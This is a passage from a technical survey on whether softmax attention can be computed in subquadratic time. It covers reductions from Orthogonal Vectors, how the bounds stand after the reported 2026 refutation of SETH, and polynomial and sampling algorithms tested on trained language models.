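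The constants in this proof are large. For the illustrative gap of one coordinate in 32, the formulas in the paper allow entries up to about 36√(ln n), which is 133 for a million vectors. The elementary reduction needed entries of only 43 at d = 128. Gap amplification gives smaller entries only when n is large enough that the slower growth of √(log n) compared with log n outweighs the larger constants.

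The padding keys also receive nearly all the weight, so the outputs are tiny whether or not a close pair exists. To tell the two cases apart, the attention algorithm has to be accurate to within n raised to a negative power, which is −1,882 for the same illustrative gap. A fast algorithm with an error of n⁻¹⁰⁰ would be exact for any practical purpose, and this proof would not rule it out.

Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, remove this weakness by changing the padding. Like the extra key in the elementary reduction, their n dummy keys are all zero and have value 0, so each has a score of 0 and a weight of 1. Extra coordinates in the real keys lower their scores by a constant, chosen so that close pairs score above 0 and far pairs score below it. A close key then scores at least 2 ln n, so its weight is at least n², while each far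 key scores at most −ln n, so its weight is at most 1/n.

If a close key exists, the output is at least n²/(n² + n) = n/(n + 1). If all the keys are far, their total weight is at most 1 and the output is at most 1/(n + 1). For a million vectors, these bounds are about 0.999999 and 0.000001, so an output that is off by 0.49 is still accurate enough to distinguish the two cases. The entries grow no faster than in Alman and Song's proof.

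### The first proof for attention

Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) gave the first lower bound of this kind for attention in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*. They derived it from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted. But because the derivation goes through OV, the bound also holds under the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, as Huang and Chen point out for attention lower bounds in general.

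The proof first turns small overlaps into large inner products. It extends each vector a with its complement, and replaces each vector b with its complement followed by d ones. The inner product of the new vectors is d − a · b, which equals d exactly when the original pair is orthogonal. In the desk example, a₂ becomes (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and b₂ becomes (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Their inner product is 4, the number of days. For a₁ and b₂, which clash on two days, the inner product is 2.

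The second step multiplies the new b vectors by a scale C and puts them in one matrix with the new a vectors. This matrix serves as both queries and keys. Keys made from a have value 0, and keys made from b have value 1. If attention omits the softmax division, C = 2 ln n is enough, because raising the inner product by 1 then multiplies the weight by n². One larger weight therefore exceeds the sum of n smaller ones.

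With the softmax, the keys made from a also enter the denominator, and their weights vary from row to row. Duman Keles and colleagues overcome this variation by raising C to ln n + d, which is about 142 for a million vectors with 128 coordinates. The scores then become so large that the keys made from b can take almost all the weight in both cases, and the two outputs may differ only in how close they are to 1. The theorem therefore rules out fast algorithms only if their additive error is at most n^(−3d) · e^(−3d²), which is about 10^(−23,650) for the same n and d. The smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit floating-point format is about 10^(−324).

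The result is much stronger for relative error, where the permitted error is a fraction of the true output. Duman Keles and colleagues swap the values, so that keys made from a have value 1 and those made from b have value 0. An orthogonal pair then pushes the output much closer to zero, and the permitted error shrinks with it. If the hypothesis is true and d grows faster than log n, no truly subquadratic algorithm can keep the relative error within any fixed fraction below 1.

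The lower bounds also cover some variants of attention. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to neighbours within a window of w tokens, which takes on the order of nw steps. The proof shows that no algorithm can reduce the product nw by a fixed power. It arranges two lists of about √(nw) vectors along the sequence so that every pair falls within some window. Another variant replaces the inner product with the distance between query and key, as some fast attention methods do. For that variant, the proof covers exact computation and approximation with relative error, but it covers additive error only when the error is extremely small.

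### Worst-case inputs

All these proofs show that a truly subquadratic algorithm that stayed within the error limit on every permitted input would solve OV in truly subquadratic time. So if the hypothesis is true, every truly subquadratic algorithm exceeds the limit on some permitted input. That input can differ between algorithms, since a program could store the right output for any particular input in advance. The proofs don't show how to find the input on which a given algorithm fails.

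Using a randomised algorithm doesn't get around the lower bound. Duman Keles and colleagues left open whether such an algorithm could be fast and correct with high probability. But the translations from OV involve no randomness, so a fast randomised attention algorithm that worked on every input would give a fast randomised algorithm for OV. Haverbeck and colleagues make the same point about the problem they start from. The usual form of the hypothesis rules out fast randomised algorithms too.

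A lower bound for the worst input implies little about typical inputs. Suppose each coordinate of every vector is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two vectors with 128 coordinates are then orthogonal with probability (3/4)¹²⁸, or about 10⁻¹⁶. Two lists of a million vectors each form 10¹² pairs, so the chance that any pair is orthogonal is about 1 in 10,000, and a program that always answers "no" would be right on about 99.99% of such inputs.

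Approximate closest pair is also easier on average. Rubinstein cites an algorithm by Valiant that solves an average-case variant in about n^1.62 steps for any constant ε, although the hypothesis rules out that exponent in the worst case. For attention, Duman Keles and colleagues name average-case hardness as an open direction, and Haverbeck and colleagues say their results don't rule out algorithms that perform well in practice or that exploit structure in the input.

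These proofs apply even less directly to a trained model. The proofs rely on setting every coordinate of the queries and keys freely, but a trained model computes them from the tokens of a text, so a hard instance of OV might never arise in a given head, whatever the text.

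## Which assumption the lower bounds now rest on

The reductions from the Orthogonal Vectors problem (OV) rule out fast attention only if OV is hard. For two decades, the main reason to believe the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis (OVH), which says that OV is hard, was a theorem Ryan Williams published in 2005. It derives OVH from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which several papers on attention name as their assumption. SETH was refuted in October 2026, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to believe OVH.

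### From logical formulas to orthogonal vectors

k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether N variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a given list holds. Each clause contains at most k variables, any of which may be negated, and holds if at least one of its entries is true. Trying all assignments takes about 2^N steps.

*Computational Complexity* states the two standard conjectures about how fast an algorithm can solve k-SAT on N variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, says that there is some c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cN) steps. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) says that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)N) steps. SETH implies ETH, so an algorithm that refuted ETH would also refute SETH.

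Williams's proof splits the formula's N variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(N/2) possible assignments, and each assignment becomes a vector with one coordinate per clause. The coordinate is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. A clause fails only when neither half satisfies it, so the inner product of two vectors, one from each half, counts the clauses that fail under the combined assignment. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some such pair is orthogonal.

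*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) has a small example with x₁ and x₂ in one half and y₁ and y₂ in the other. The clauses are (x₁ or y₁), (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁). With 1 for true and 0 for false, the two lists of vectors are:

| x₁, x₂ | Vector | y₁, y₂ | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | (0, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | (0, 1, 1) |
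| 1, 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1, 1 | (0, 0, 1) |

Taking x = (0, 1) and y = (1, 0) gives the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which are orthogonal, so this assignment satisfies the formula. Changing y to (0, 0) makes the first clause fail, so the inner product becomes 1. Five of the sixteen pairs are orthogonal, one for each satisfying assignment.

With N variables, each list has n = 2^(N/2) vectors, so n² = 2^N. An OV algorithm that took n^(2−δ) steps would therefore decide the formula in about 2^((1−δ/2)N) steps.

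OVH concerns vectors whose dimension is proportional to log n, so the argument above covers only k-SAT formulas with a number of clauses proportional to N, and a k-SAT formula can have far more. The sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane extends the argument to every k-SAT formula. For any η > 0, it replaces the formula with at most 2^(ηN) formulas on the same variables, each with at most a constant times N clauses. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new formulas is. With η = δ/4, solving them all takes about 2^((1−δ/4)N) steps, whatever k is, which contradicts SETH.

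### The refutation

OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with an independent one. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time. For every fixed k, the algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula in

2^(O(N log log N / √(log N)))

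steps. The ratio of log log N to √(log N) tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of N. That contradicts ETH, and therefore SETH.

Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker running time, according to Computational Complexity. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, points to a later, self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

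The ratio in the exponent shrinks slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.13 for 2^10,000 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates where the method starts to beat the best earlier ones. For counting solutions to 3-SAT formulas with as many clauses as variables, an improved version pulls ahead at about 2^420 clauses, down from 2^33,858 but still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. The refutation therefore concerns only growth rates, as the hypothesis did.

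### Which attention bounds still hold

A theorem of the form "if SETH is true, attention needs nearly quadratic time" is still correct, but it implies nothing about attention now that SETH is false. The proof is still useful if it goes from SETH to OV and then from OV to attention, because the second half doesn't depend on SETH and gives the same lower bound under OVH.

The refutation of SETH doesn't refute OVH, because Williams's theorem shows only that a fast OV algorithm would give a fast k-SAT algorithm, not the converse. Most inputs to OV don't come from a formula. With 40 variables and 100 clauses, the two lists hold about 210 million bits, while the formula takes only about 6,300, since each variable is plain, negated or absent in each clause. A k-SAT algorithm can work from the formula, but an OV algorithm must handle any two lists of that size. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search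 Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirms that the new results are not known to give a truly subquadratic algorithm for OV.

Huang and Chen checked two of the attention bounds after the refutation. They report that the reductions of Alman and Song and of Gupta and colleagues both pass through OV, so both bounds hold under OVH. The same check works for the other main results:

| Lower bound | Problem the reduction starts from | Link to OVH |
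|---|---|---|
| Duman Keles and colleagues | OV | Direct |
| Alman and Song | Approximate closest pair | Rubinstein's theorem |
| Haverbeck and colleagues | Approximate closest pair | Rubinstein's theorem |
| Gupta and colleagues | Largest inner product | Earlier reductions from OV |
| Huang and Chen | Largest inner product | Stated under OVH |
| Alman and Yu | Most similar pair of documents | Reductions from OV |

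The bound of Haverbeck and colleagues doesn't need SETH, because Rubinstein derived the hardness of approximate closest pair from OVH. Chen and Williams proved the stronger result that approximate closest pair has truly subquadratic algorithms if and only if OV does. So if someone refuted OVH, the hardness of approximate closest pair would fail too, and both Alman and Song's bound and that of Haverbeck and colleagues would lose their basis.

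The bounds for small head dimensions depend on a longer chain of reductions. An early one, in *On the Difference Between Closest, Furthest, and Orthogonal Pairs* (2017), converts OV on long vectors of zeros and ones into the same problem on much shorter vectors of integers. Later papers shortened the vectors further and reduced the resulting problem to finding the largest inner product, which attention can do. Every reduction after Williams's theorem starts from some form of OV, so the bounds can still rest on the hardness of OV without SETH.

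Alman and Song later extended their bound to gradients, which a model computes during training to adjust its weights. That result builds on the hardness of computing attention, so it should also hold under OVH.

### What else supports OVH

Before October 2026, the case for OVH was that a fast OV algorithm would imply a much faster algorithm for k-SAT, which almost nobody expected. Such a k-SAT algorithm now exists anyway, so the implication is no longer a reason to doubt that OV could be solved faster.

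Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt (1990). It allows algorithms slightly faster than exponential but rules out 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for formulas of length L, for every ε > 0. They show that this preserves many lower bounds derived from ETH, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. The hypothesis doesn't support OVH, however. Splitting the variables produces two lists of 2^(N/2) vectors, so even a linear-time OV algorithm would give a k-SAT algorithm with about 2^(N/2) steps. For large N the new algorithms are already faster than that, so no conjecture consistent with them can support OVH through this reduction.

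Some support comes from a different conjecture, which states that no algorithm decides formulas with clauses of unlimited length in 2^((1−ε)N) steps times a polynomial in the number of clauses. Brunner and colleagues say that this conjecture remains open. Williams's splitting step works for clauses of any length, so the conjecture implies that OV has no algorithm taking n^(2−δ) steps times a polynomial in the dimension d. This bound is weaker than OVH because it does not rule out algorithms that are fast only when d is proportional to log n. Formulas with long clauses have no suitable sparsification lemma to reduce the dimension. The simple reduction in the previous section works in any dimension, so the conjecture still implies a lower bound for attention when the head dimension can grow faster than log n and the entries can be large.

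The Hyperclique Hypothesis used to support this weaker statement too. It concerns hypergraphs, in which an edge can join more than two vertices. If every edge joins three vertices, a hyperclique on four vertices is a set of four in which every three form an edge. The hypothesis held that finding one in a hypergraph with n vertices takes about n⁴ steps, with similar claims for larger cases. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes O(n^3.99999) steps for this case, and lists OV in moderate dimension among the problems whose lower bounds relied on the hypothesis.

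### How fast OV algorithms are

For vectors with c log n coordinates, the best known OV algorithm takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (Choudhury, Limaye and colleagues, 2026) credits the algorithm to Abboud, Williams and Yu, and its later deterministic version to Chan and Williams. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm base 2, the exponent would be 1.5 for c = 4, 1.75 for c = 16 and 1.875 for c = 256. The exponent approaches 2 as c grows, so the algorithm doesn't refute OVH.

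Algorithms for short vectors have improved more. An earlier method by Williams took about 1.35^d · n steps. *Faster Algorithms for k-Orthogonal Vectors* (Dürr, Kipouridis and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 1.16^d · n. For a million vectors with 64 coordinates, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ steps, compared with 10¹² for checking every pair, ignoring constants. The advantage ends when d reaches about 4.7 log₂ n, which is about 93 coordinates for a million vectors. This progress doesn't contradict OVH, which only requires the problem to be hard when d is some large multiple of log n.

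The hypothesis is still in use. Chukhin called it open in November 2026, and *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (Hajiaghayi and Monemizadeh, 15 November 2026) derives a lower bound from its randomised form. Nobody had announced a refutation by early December 2026.

### Proofs in restricted models

Several researchers have proved versions of OVH without assumptions, but only for restricted kinds of computation. *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (Kane and Williams, 2017) does this for Boolean formulas and branching programs. A Boolean formula combines input bits with logical operations and can use each intermediate result only once. A branching program is a kind of flowchart that reads one input bit at a time and stores only its current position. Choudhury and colleagues raised the bound for formulas to the order of n²d, which matches the work needed to check every pair.

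The lower bound for formulas comes from counting the different functions a formula must be able to compute. Suppose every vector in the first list except one, a, is set to all ones. Only a zero vector could be orthogonal to those others, so the answer depends on whether a is orthogonal to anything in the second list. Varying the second list produces roughly 2^(nd) different functions of a. If the formula reads the bits of a in s places, fixing the rest of the input can turn it into only about 2^(O(s)) functions, so s must be at least of order nd. The same holds for each of the n vectors in the first list, so the formula's total size must be at least of order n²d.

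This is weak evidence about ordinary programs. The same counting argument gives a nearly quadratic bound on formulas that decide whether a list of n numbers contains a duplicate, yet a program can do this in about n log n steps by sorting the list. Sorting reuses intermediate results, which a formula can't do.

Chukhin proved a version of OVH for constant-depth circuits, which have a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, each with any number of inputs. Three layers are enough to check every pair. The first checks whether at least one of the two bits is 0 for each pair and coordinate, the second whether this is true in every coordinate of a pair, and the third whether it is true for at least one pair. Chukhin showed that adding more layers, up to any fixed number, can't reduce the number of gates below n^(2−ε) when the dimension is a large enough power of log n. A three-layer circuit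 needs on the order of n² connections once the dimension is slightly above log₂ n.

Constant-depth circuits can express exhaustive search, but they need exponentially many gates for some very easy tasks, such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, which a program can do in one pass. Choudhury and colleagues also prove a nearly quadratic bound for circuits that use only AND and OR gates to compute the opposite answer to OV. For circuits without such restrictions, theorists haven't proved even a lower bound that grows faster than linearly for any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

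The hyperclique problem shows how an algorithm can get around limits of this kind. Fischer describes two earlier results suggesting that algebraic methods couldn't beat exhaustive search. The number of hypercliques on four vertices is a sum of products of four numbers, one from each of four tables A, B, C and D. One result showed that any method which multiplies one combination of entries from each table needs about n⁴ products. The other covered methods that combine the tables in a fixed order, such as A with B and C with D, and then combine the results.

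Both results were correct. Fischer's algorithm escapes them by combining the tables in different orders for different parts of the sum. It relies on an identity whose simplest form is

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ + (u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂).

With u₁ = 3, u₂ = 1, v₁ = 5 and v₂ = 2, the left side is 15 + 2 = 17 and the right side is 6 + 5 + 6 = 17. The identity swaps the partners in each product and adds one correction term. After the swap, some parts of the sum are quick to compute in one order and others in another. According to Fischer, the refutations of ETH use a closely related idea.

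### The fall of 3SUM and shortest paths

The strongest reason to doubt OVH is that similar conjectures have turned out to be false. Earlier in October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted two that theorists had relied on about as heavily as OVH. One was about 3SUM, and the other was about all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook method for all-pairs shortest paths takes on the order of n³ steps for n points, and the new algorithm takes O(n^2.9995).

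3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths both reduce to the problem of finding which edges of a sparse network belong to a triangle. Many researchers considered this one of the most reliably hard problems in the field, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* says "the evidence seemed good." When a variant of it turned out to have a faster algorithm, the reductions that had served as evidence of hardness yielded faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths too. OVH is supported by a similar set of reductions, so the number of problems connected to OV is not much evidence that OV is hard.

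Years of failing to find a fast algorithm don't show that one must be complicated. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a truly subquadratic algorithm for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain and relies on simple subtraction tricks.

The October paper's method sped up every problem in its opening list except OV and satisfiability. SETH, which is a hypothesis about satisfiability, was refuted later that month.

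The method doesn't solve OV in fewer than n² steps because it handles at most n²/√d inner products per batch, and each batch takes about n²/d^0.063 steps. In OV, any pair might be the orthogonal one, so an algorithm would need about √d batches to cover them all, for a total of about n² · d^0.437 steps.

A follow-up paper, *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026), identifies a structural difference between 3SUM and OV. In 3SUM, any two of the three numbers determine the third. In OV, if one vector has a 0 in some coordinate, the other can have either value there. The paper considers problems that apply a fixed rule to each coordinate of three vectors. Some rules can encode a coordinate of OV, and problems with such a rule have no truly subquadratic algorithm if OVH is true. Rules in which any two entries determine the third can't encode OV in this way. The technique for 3SUM therefore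 doesn't directly apply to OV, though an unrelated technique might work.

### What a refutation of OVH would change

A truly subquadratic algorithm for OV in every dimension proportional to log n would remove the basis for the lower bounds in the table, but it wouldn't necessarily give a fast algorithm for attention.

A fast OV algorithm would speed up some problems that resemble attention. For example, by the equivalence of Chen and Williams, it would give a truly subquadratic algorithm for finding the largest inner product between two lists of 0/1 vectors. But attention needs a result for every query, uses real-valued vectors, and combines the values of all the keys instead of picking one best match. Huang and Chen leave open whether faster algorithms for finding each query's largest inner product would lead to faster attention, even when the head dimension is a constant of at least four.

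A refutation might also change the limits little in practice. Suppose the fastest possible OV algorithm took n^1.9992 steps, like the new one for 3SUM. Attention accurate enough for the reduction would then need at least that many steps on worst-case inputs, ignoring smaller factors, and at practical lengths that is almost as many as n^2.

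## The conditions: head dimension, size of scores and permitted error

Even if the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis (OVH) is true, attention is hard only when the head dimension and the entries of the queries and keys are large enough and the permitted error is small enough. Under other conditions, there are fast algorithms that work on every input. Most of them replace the exponential in the softmax with a polynomial.

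### The polynomial method

The exponential is what prevents an algorithm from combining all the keys and values into one total that serves every query. A polynomial allows this shortcut, because a power of an inner product is itself the inner product of two longer vectors. The Taylor series for the exponential begins eˢ ≈ 1 + s + s²/2, where s = q · k. (The division by √d can go into the query.) For vectors with two coordinates, let

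φ(x) = (1, x₁, x₂, x₁²/√2, x₁x₂, x₂²/√2)

Multiplying out gives φ(q) · φ(k) = 1 + q · k + (q · k)²/2. The approximate weight is therefore an inner product of two vectors with six coordinates, known as features. The algorithm has three steps:

1. For each key, compute φ(k), multiply it by each coordinate of the value, and add the results to a running total. Add φ(k) itself to a second total.
2. For each query, compute φ(q) and multiply it with both totals.
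3. Divide the first result by the second.

The method never compares a query with an individual key. With r features, it takes on the order of nrd steps instead of n²d, so it saves work only if r is smaller than n. It also works with a causal mask, because each query can use the totals accumulated up to its own position.

In the three-token example from the first section, token 3 had scores of 2, 0 and 1 and an output of (9.10, 3.35). The degree-2 polynomial gives (8.82, 4.12), and the degree-4 polynomial gives (9.07, 3.46).

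A polynomial of degree p in d coordinates has "d + p choose p" features. The table lists this number for d = 128, along with the polynomial's value at scores of 2 and 14. The exponential is 7.39 at a score of 2 and about 1,203,000 at a score of 14.

| Degree | Features | Value at score 2 | Value at score 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 8,385 | 5 | 113 |
| 4 | 12,082,785 | 7 | 2,171 |
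| 8 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 7.39 | 74,628 |
| 19 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 7.39 | 1,110,000 |

A polynomial of degree 4 approximates the exponential well enough at a score of 2, but its degree is far too low for a score of 14. Suppose one key has a score of 14 and a million others have a score of 0. Softmax gives the first key 55 percent of the weight, but the polynomial gives it only 0.2 percent. Large negative scores also cause errors. At a score of −14 the exponential is almost zero, but the polynomial of degree 2 is 85, so a key with that score gets nearly as much weight as one with a score of 14.

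Heinsen and Kozachkov's Taylor approximation belongs to this family. They say it evaluates attention to any precision with a constant amount of computation per token. That amount is constant in n for a fixed degree, but more precision requires a higher degree. At degree 4 with d = 128, the totals for one head hold about 1.6 billion numbers, as many as that head's KV cache would hold for six million tokens.

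### Where the polynomial stays small

Alman and Song worked out when a low-degree polynomial is accurate enough. They divide inner products by d, so if no entry of the queries and keys exceeds B in absolute value, every score lies between −B² and B². They fit a polynomial to this whole range instead of expanding around zero, and require every weight to be within a small fraction ε of its true value. The softmax denominators are then within the same fraction, and the output is off by at most about 2ε times the largest value. The necessary degree is on the order of the larger of B² and log(1/ε) / log(log(1/ε)/B²).

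Suppose d is at most proportional to log n and ε shrinks as a power of n. If B grows more slowly than √(log n), both expressions grow more slowly than log n. The number of features then grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and the whole algorithm runs in n^(1+o(1)) time.

If B is of order √(log n), the degree is of order log n, like the dimension, and the number of features can become a fixed power of n. For example, if n is a million, log₂ n is about 20. When the degree and the dimension are both 20, there are "40 choose 20" features, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹. Using them would take far more computation than comparing each query with a million keys.

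The threshold for B is a growth rate, √(log n), rather than a particular number. When B is a small enough multiple of √(log n), the polynomial method is still truly subquadratic. But if OVH is true, Alman and Song's lower bound implies that for each running-time exponent below 2, there is a larger multiple at which no algorithm achieves that exponent.

### Small entries rule out sharp recall

The same limit on B that makes the algorithm fast also prevents attention from concentrating on a single token. Before normalisation, every key has a weight between e^(−B²) and e^(B²), so with n keys, no key can receive more than e^(2B²)/n of the total weight. For a million keys, this maximum is 0.0007 percent when B = 1 and 0.3 percent when B = 2. It shrinks almost as fast as 1/n throughout Alman and Song's near-linear regime.

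A head in this regime can still favour a large group of keys. With B = 1, half the weight can go to as few as 119,000 keys out of a million. That is useful for averaging over much of a text, but not for copying the value of one particular token.

To give one key as much weight as 999,999 others combined, when those others share a lower score, a head needs a score gap of ln(999,999), about 13.8. Scores between −B² and B² can differ by that much only if B is at least 2.63. For n keys, the minimum B is about √(½ ln n), the same order as the threshold for hardness. So when d is of order log n, the polynomial method can't provide a near-linear algorithm for heads that retrieve single tokens. This doesn't prove that recall is hard, since a hash table can do exact recall quickly.

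These values of B need converting before they can be compared with a trained model's entries. Standard models divide inner products by √d, which for d = 128 makes the scores 11.3 times as large as Alman and Song's scaling would for the same entries. Multiplying a model's query and key entries by the fourth root of d, here 3.36, corrects for the difference, so an entry bound of 2.63 in the theorem corresponds to 0.78 in the model. Huang and Chen don't divide the inner products, so the same bound is 0.23 in their convention.

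### Scores in trained models

Schröder and Mackey (*WildCat*, 2026) measured how large the scores could get in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with a head dimension of 128. They first subtracted the mean key from every key, which changes all of a query's scores by the same amount and so leaves the output unchanged. They then multiplied the lengths of the longest query and key vectors and divided by √d, which gives an upper bound on every score. The table shows the ratio of this bound to ln n, averaged over all layers and ten long question-answering texts, and the bound that the ratio implies.

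| Tokens | Score bound divided by ln n | Score bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.55 | 26 |
| 256 | 6.70 | 37 |
| 4,096 | 5.86 | 49 |
| 16,384 | 5.63 | 55 |

For sharp recall, one key's score must exceed the others by about ln n, so that its weight matches all of theirs combined. The ratio compares the bound with this gap. At 16,384 tokens the gap is 9.7 and the bound is more than five times that, which leaves ample room for sharp recall. The actual scores may be well below the bound, because the longest query and the longest key need not point in the same direction. Alman and Song's algorithm requires the ratio to approach zero as n grows. The ratio falls slowly over the measured range, but the bound itself keeps rising.

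In *Support Basis*, Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026) plotted the individual query and key entries of four models (TinyLlama-1.1B, OPT-1.3B, Phi-2 and LLaDA-8B) and found that the bounded-entry condition rarely holds. In layer 10 of TinyLlama, the plot extends to about −15, while √(ln n) is 3.7 for a million tokens. If these are the model's raw entries, converting them to Alman and Song's scaling would move them further outside the bound.

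The condition matters in practice. When Aliakbarpour and colleagues ran Alman and Song's algorithm on downstream tasks, it scored 0 percent.

### Computing the large entries separately

Aliakbarpour and colleagues' own method relies on large entries being rare. It splits the table of scores into two parts:

- The first part contains every row whose query has an entry above a threshold T, and every column whose key has one. The algorithm computes these scores exactly.
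- The second part contains all the other scores. Their queries and keys have only small entries, so the polynomial method applies.

If at most n^α entries are large, the exact part takes on the order of n^(1+α)d steps, which is truly subquadratic when α is below 1. To bound the number of large entries, Aliakbarpour and colleagues assume the entries are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning large values are at least as rare as in a bell curve. The expected number of large entries is at most 2n · d · exp(−T²/σ²), where T is the cutoff for a large entry and σ measures the spread. If T is c√(ln n), this bound becomes 2d · n^(1−c²/σ²).

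The assumption fits the shape of the plotted distributions, but a single large entry puts a query's entire row in the slow part. If 1 percent of entries were large and scattered at random, 72 percent of queries with 128 coordinates would contain at least one, and only about 8 percent of query-key pairs would be left for the fast method. If the large entries were concentrated in the same coordinate of every vector, the independence assumption would fail and every row could be slow. Even so, Aliakbarpour and colleagues report that their method ran faster than exact attention and performed comparably on downstream tasks.

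They also give a subquadratic algorithm that requires no assumption about the distribution. Its error bound includes a factor of exp(B² − 2b²), where B and b are the largest and smallest absolute values of the entries. With B = 5 and b near zero, this factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰, so the bound is of little use for matrices with large entries.

*Improved Algorithms for Kernel Matrix-Vector Multiplication Under Sparsity Assumptions* (2025) uses a condition compatible with sharp attention. It studies Gaussian kernel matrices, which record how close each query is to each key and can be derived from attention matrices. In matrices from pretrained language models, the sum of the largest n of the n² entries was comparable to the sum of the rest. The paper gives a subquadratic algorithm for approximately multiplying such a matrix by a vector. The guarantee again depends on a property of the input, so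 it doesn't conflict with the worst-case lower bounds.

### Replacing many keys with a few

Schröder and Mackey's WildCat method keeps a small set of r keys. It picks them one at a time, at random, favouring keys that the ones already chosen represent badly. It then approximates the effect of every other key by a weighted combination of the chosen keys, and combines the values using the same weights. This takes on the order of nr² + nrd steps.

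Schröder and Mackey bound r using a Taylor polynomial as a benchmark, since a polynomial with few features implies that a few well-chosen keys are enough. Their analysis extends the near-linear regime to larger B and larger d. When d grows more slowly than log n, B can reach the order of √(log n), and for fixed d it can grow faster still. When the entries are small enough, d can grow slightly faster than log n. For fixed d, sharp recall is possible in near-linear time, at least for large enough n.

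The authors conclude that their guarantee covers Qwen2.5-7B because its head dimension is fixed and the measured ratio doesn't grow. This is correct as a statement about growth rates, but with n = 16,384, d = 128 and a ratio of 5.63, their formula gives a sufficient r of roughly n²⁴, when there are only n keys to choose from. If the ratio stayed at 5.63, the formula would give a value below n only for texts longer than 10³⁰⁰ tokens.

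The method does much better in practice than this bound suggests, though it still loses information. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.0 on 13 long-text tasks with its full KV cache. The table shows its scores with the cache compressed by WildCat.

| Share of cache kept | Average over 13 tasks | Passage retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53.0 | 99.7 |
| 1/4 | 47.3 | 98.0 |
| 1/8 | 42.1 | 87.1 |
| 1/16 | 36.6 | 62.3 |

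These averages were higher than those of the five other compression methods in the comparison. In an image classifier, WildCat replaced attention in two layers, one over 3,136 image patches and the other over 784. Accuracy fell from 82.55 to 82.19 percent, and the larger layer ran 11.6 times as fast.

### Low dimension at any temperature

In some applications, people divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A low temperature makes the scores larger and the attention sharper. The running time of the polynomial method grows exponentially with B, so it is impractical at low temperatures. Gupta and colleagues found an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of log B. For any fixed d, it takes about n^(2−1/d) steps.

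A key that scores far below a query's best match hardly affects the output, so the algorithm can ignore it. With a million keys, all those scoring more than 28 below the maximum have a combined weight of at most about a millionth of the best key's. The algorithm then fits a polynomial to the remaining range of 28, however large the scores are. The remaining keys differ from query to query, so the algorithm still has to find their feature totals for each query. These keys all lie on one side of a plane (or its equivalent in higher dimensions), and geometric data structures can total the points in such a region without visiting each one.

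Huang and Chen improved the exponent to 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. They let the algorithm include some keys below the cut-off, which does no harm and makes the regions easier to handle. In two dimensions, the algorithm picks out keys by their direction and their distance from the centre of the key set. In higher dimensions, it groups queries and keys into blocks and reduces each block to a problem with one dimension fewer.

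| Head dimension | Exponent, Gupta and colleagues | Exponent, Huang and Chen | Ideal saving over n² at a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.000 | 1,000,000 times |
| 4 | 1.750 | 1.333 | 10,000 times |
| 8 | 1.875 | 1.600 | 250 times |
| 16 | 1.938 | 1.778 | 22 times |
| 64 | 1.984 | 1.939 | 2.3 times |
| 128 | 1.992 | 1.969 | 1.5 times |

The last column uses Huang and Chen's exponent and ignores all hidden factors. For d = 128 the exponent is 2 − 2/65, which is truly subquadratic, but the saving over n² is only a factor of n^(2/65). That factor is 1.53 when n is a million and doesn't reach 10 until n is about 3 × 10³². The stated time also omits powers of log n, whose size can depend on d. At a million tokens, a single factor of log₂ n is about 20, which would outweigh the saving.

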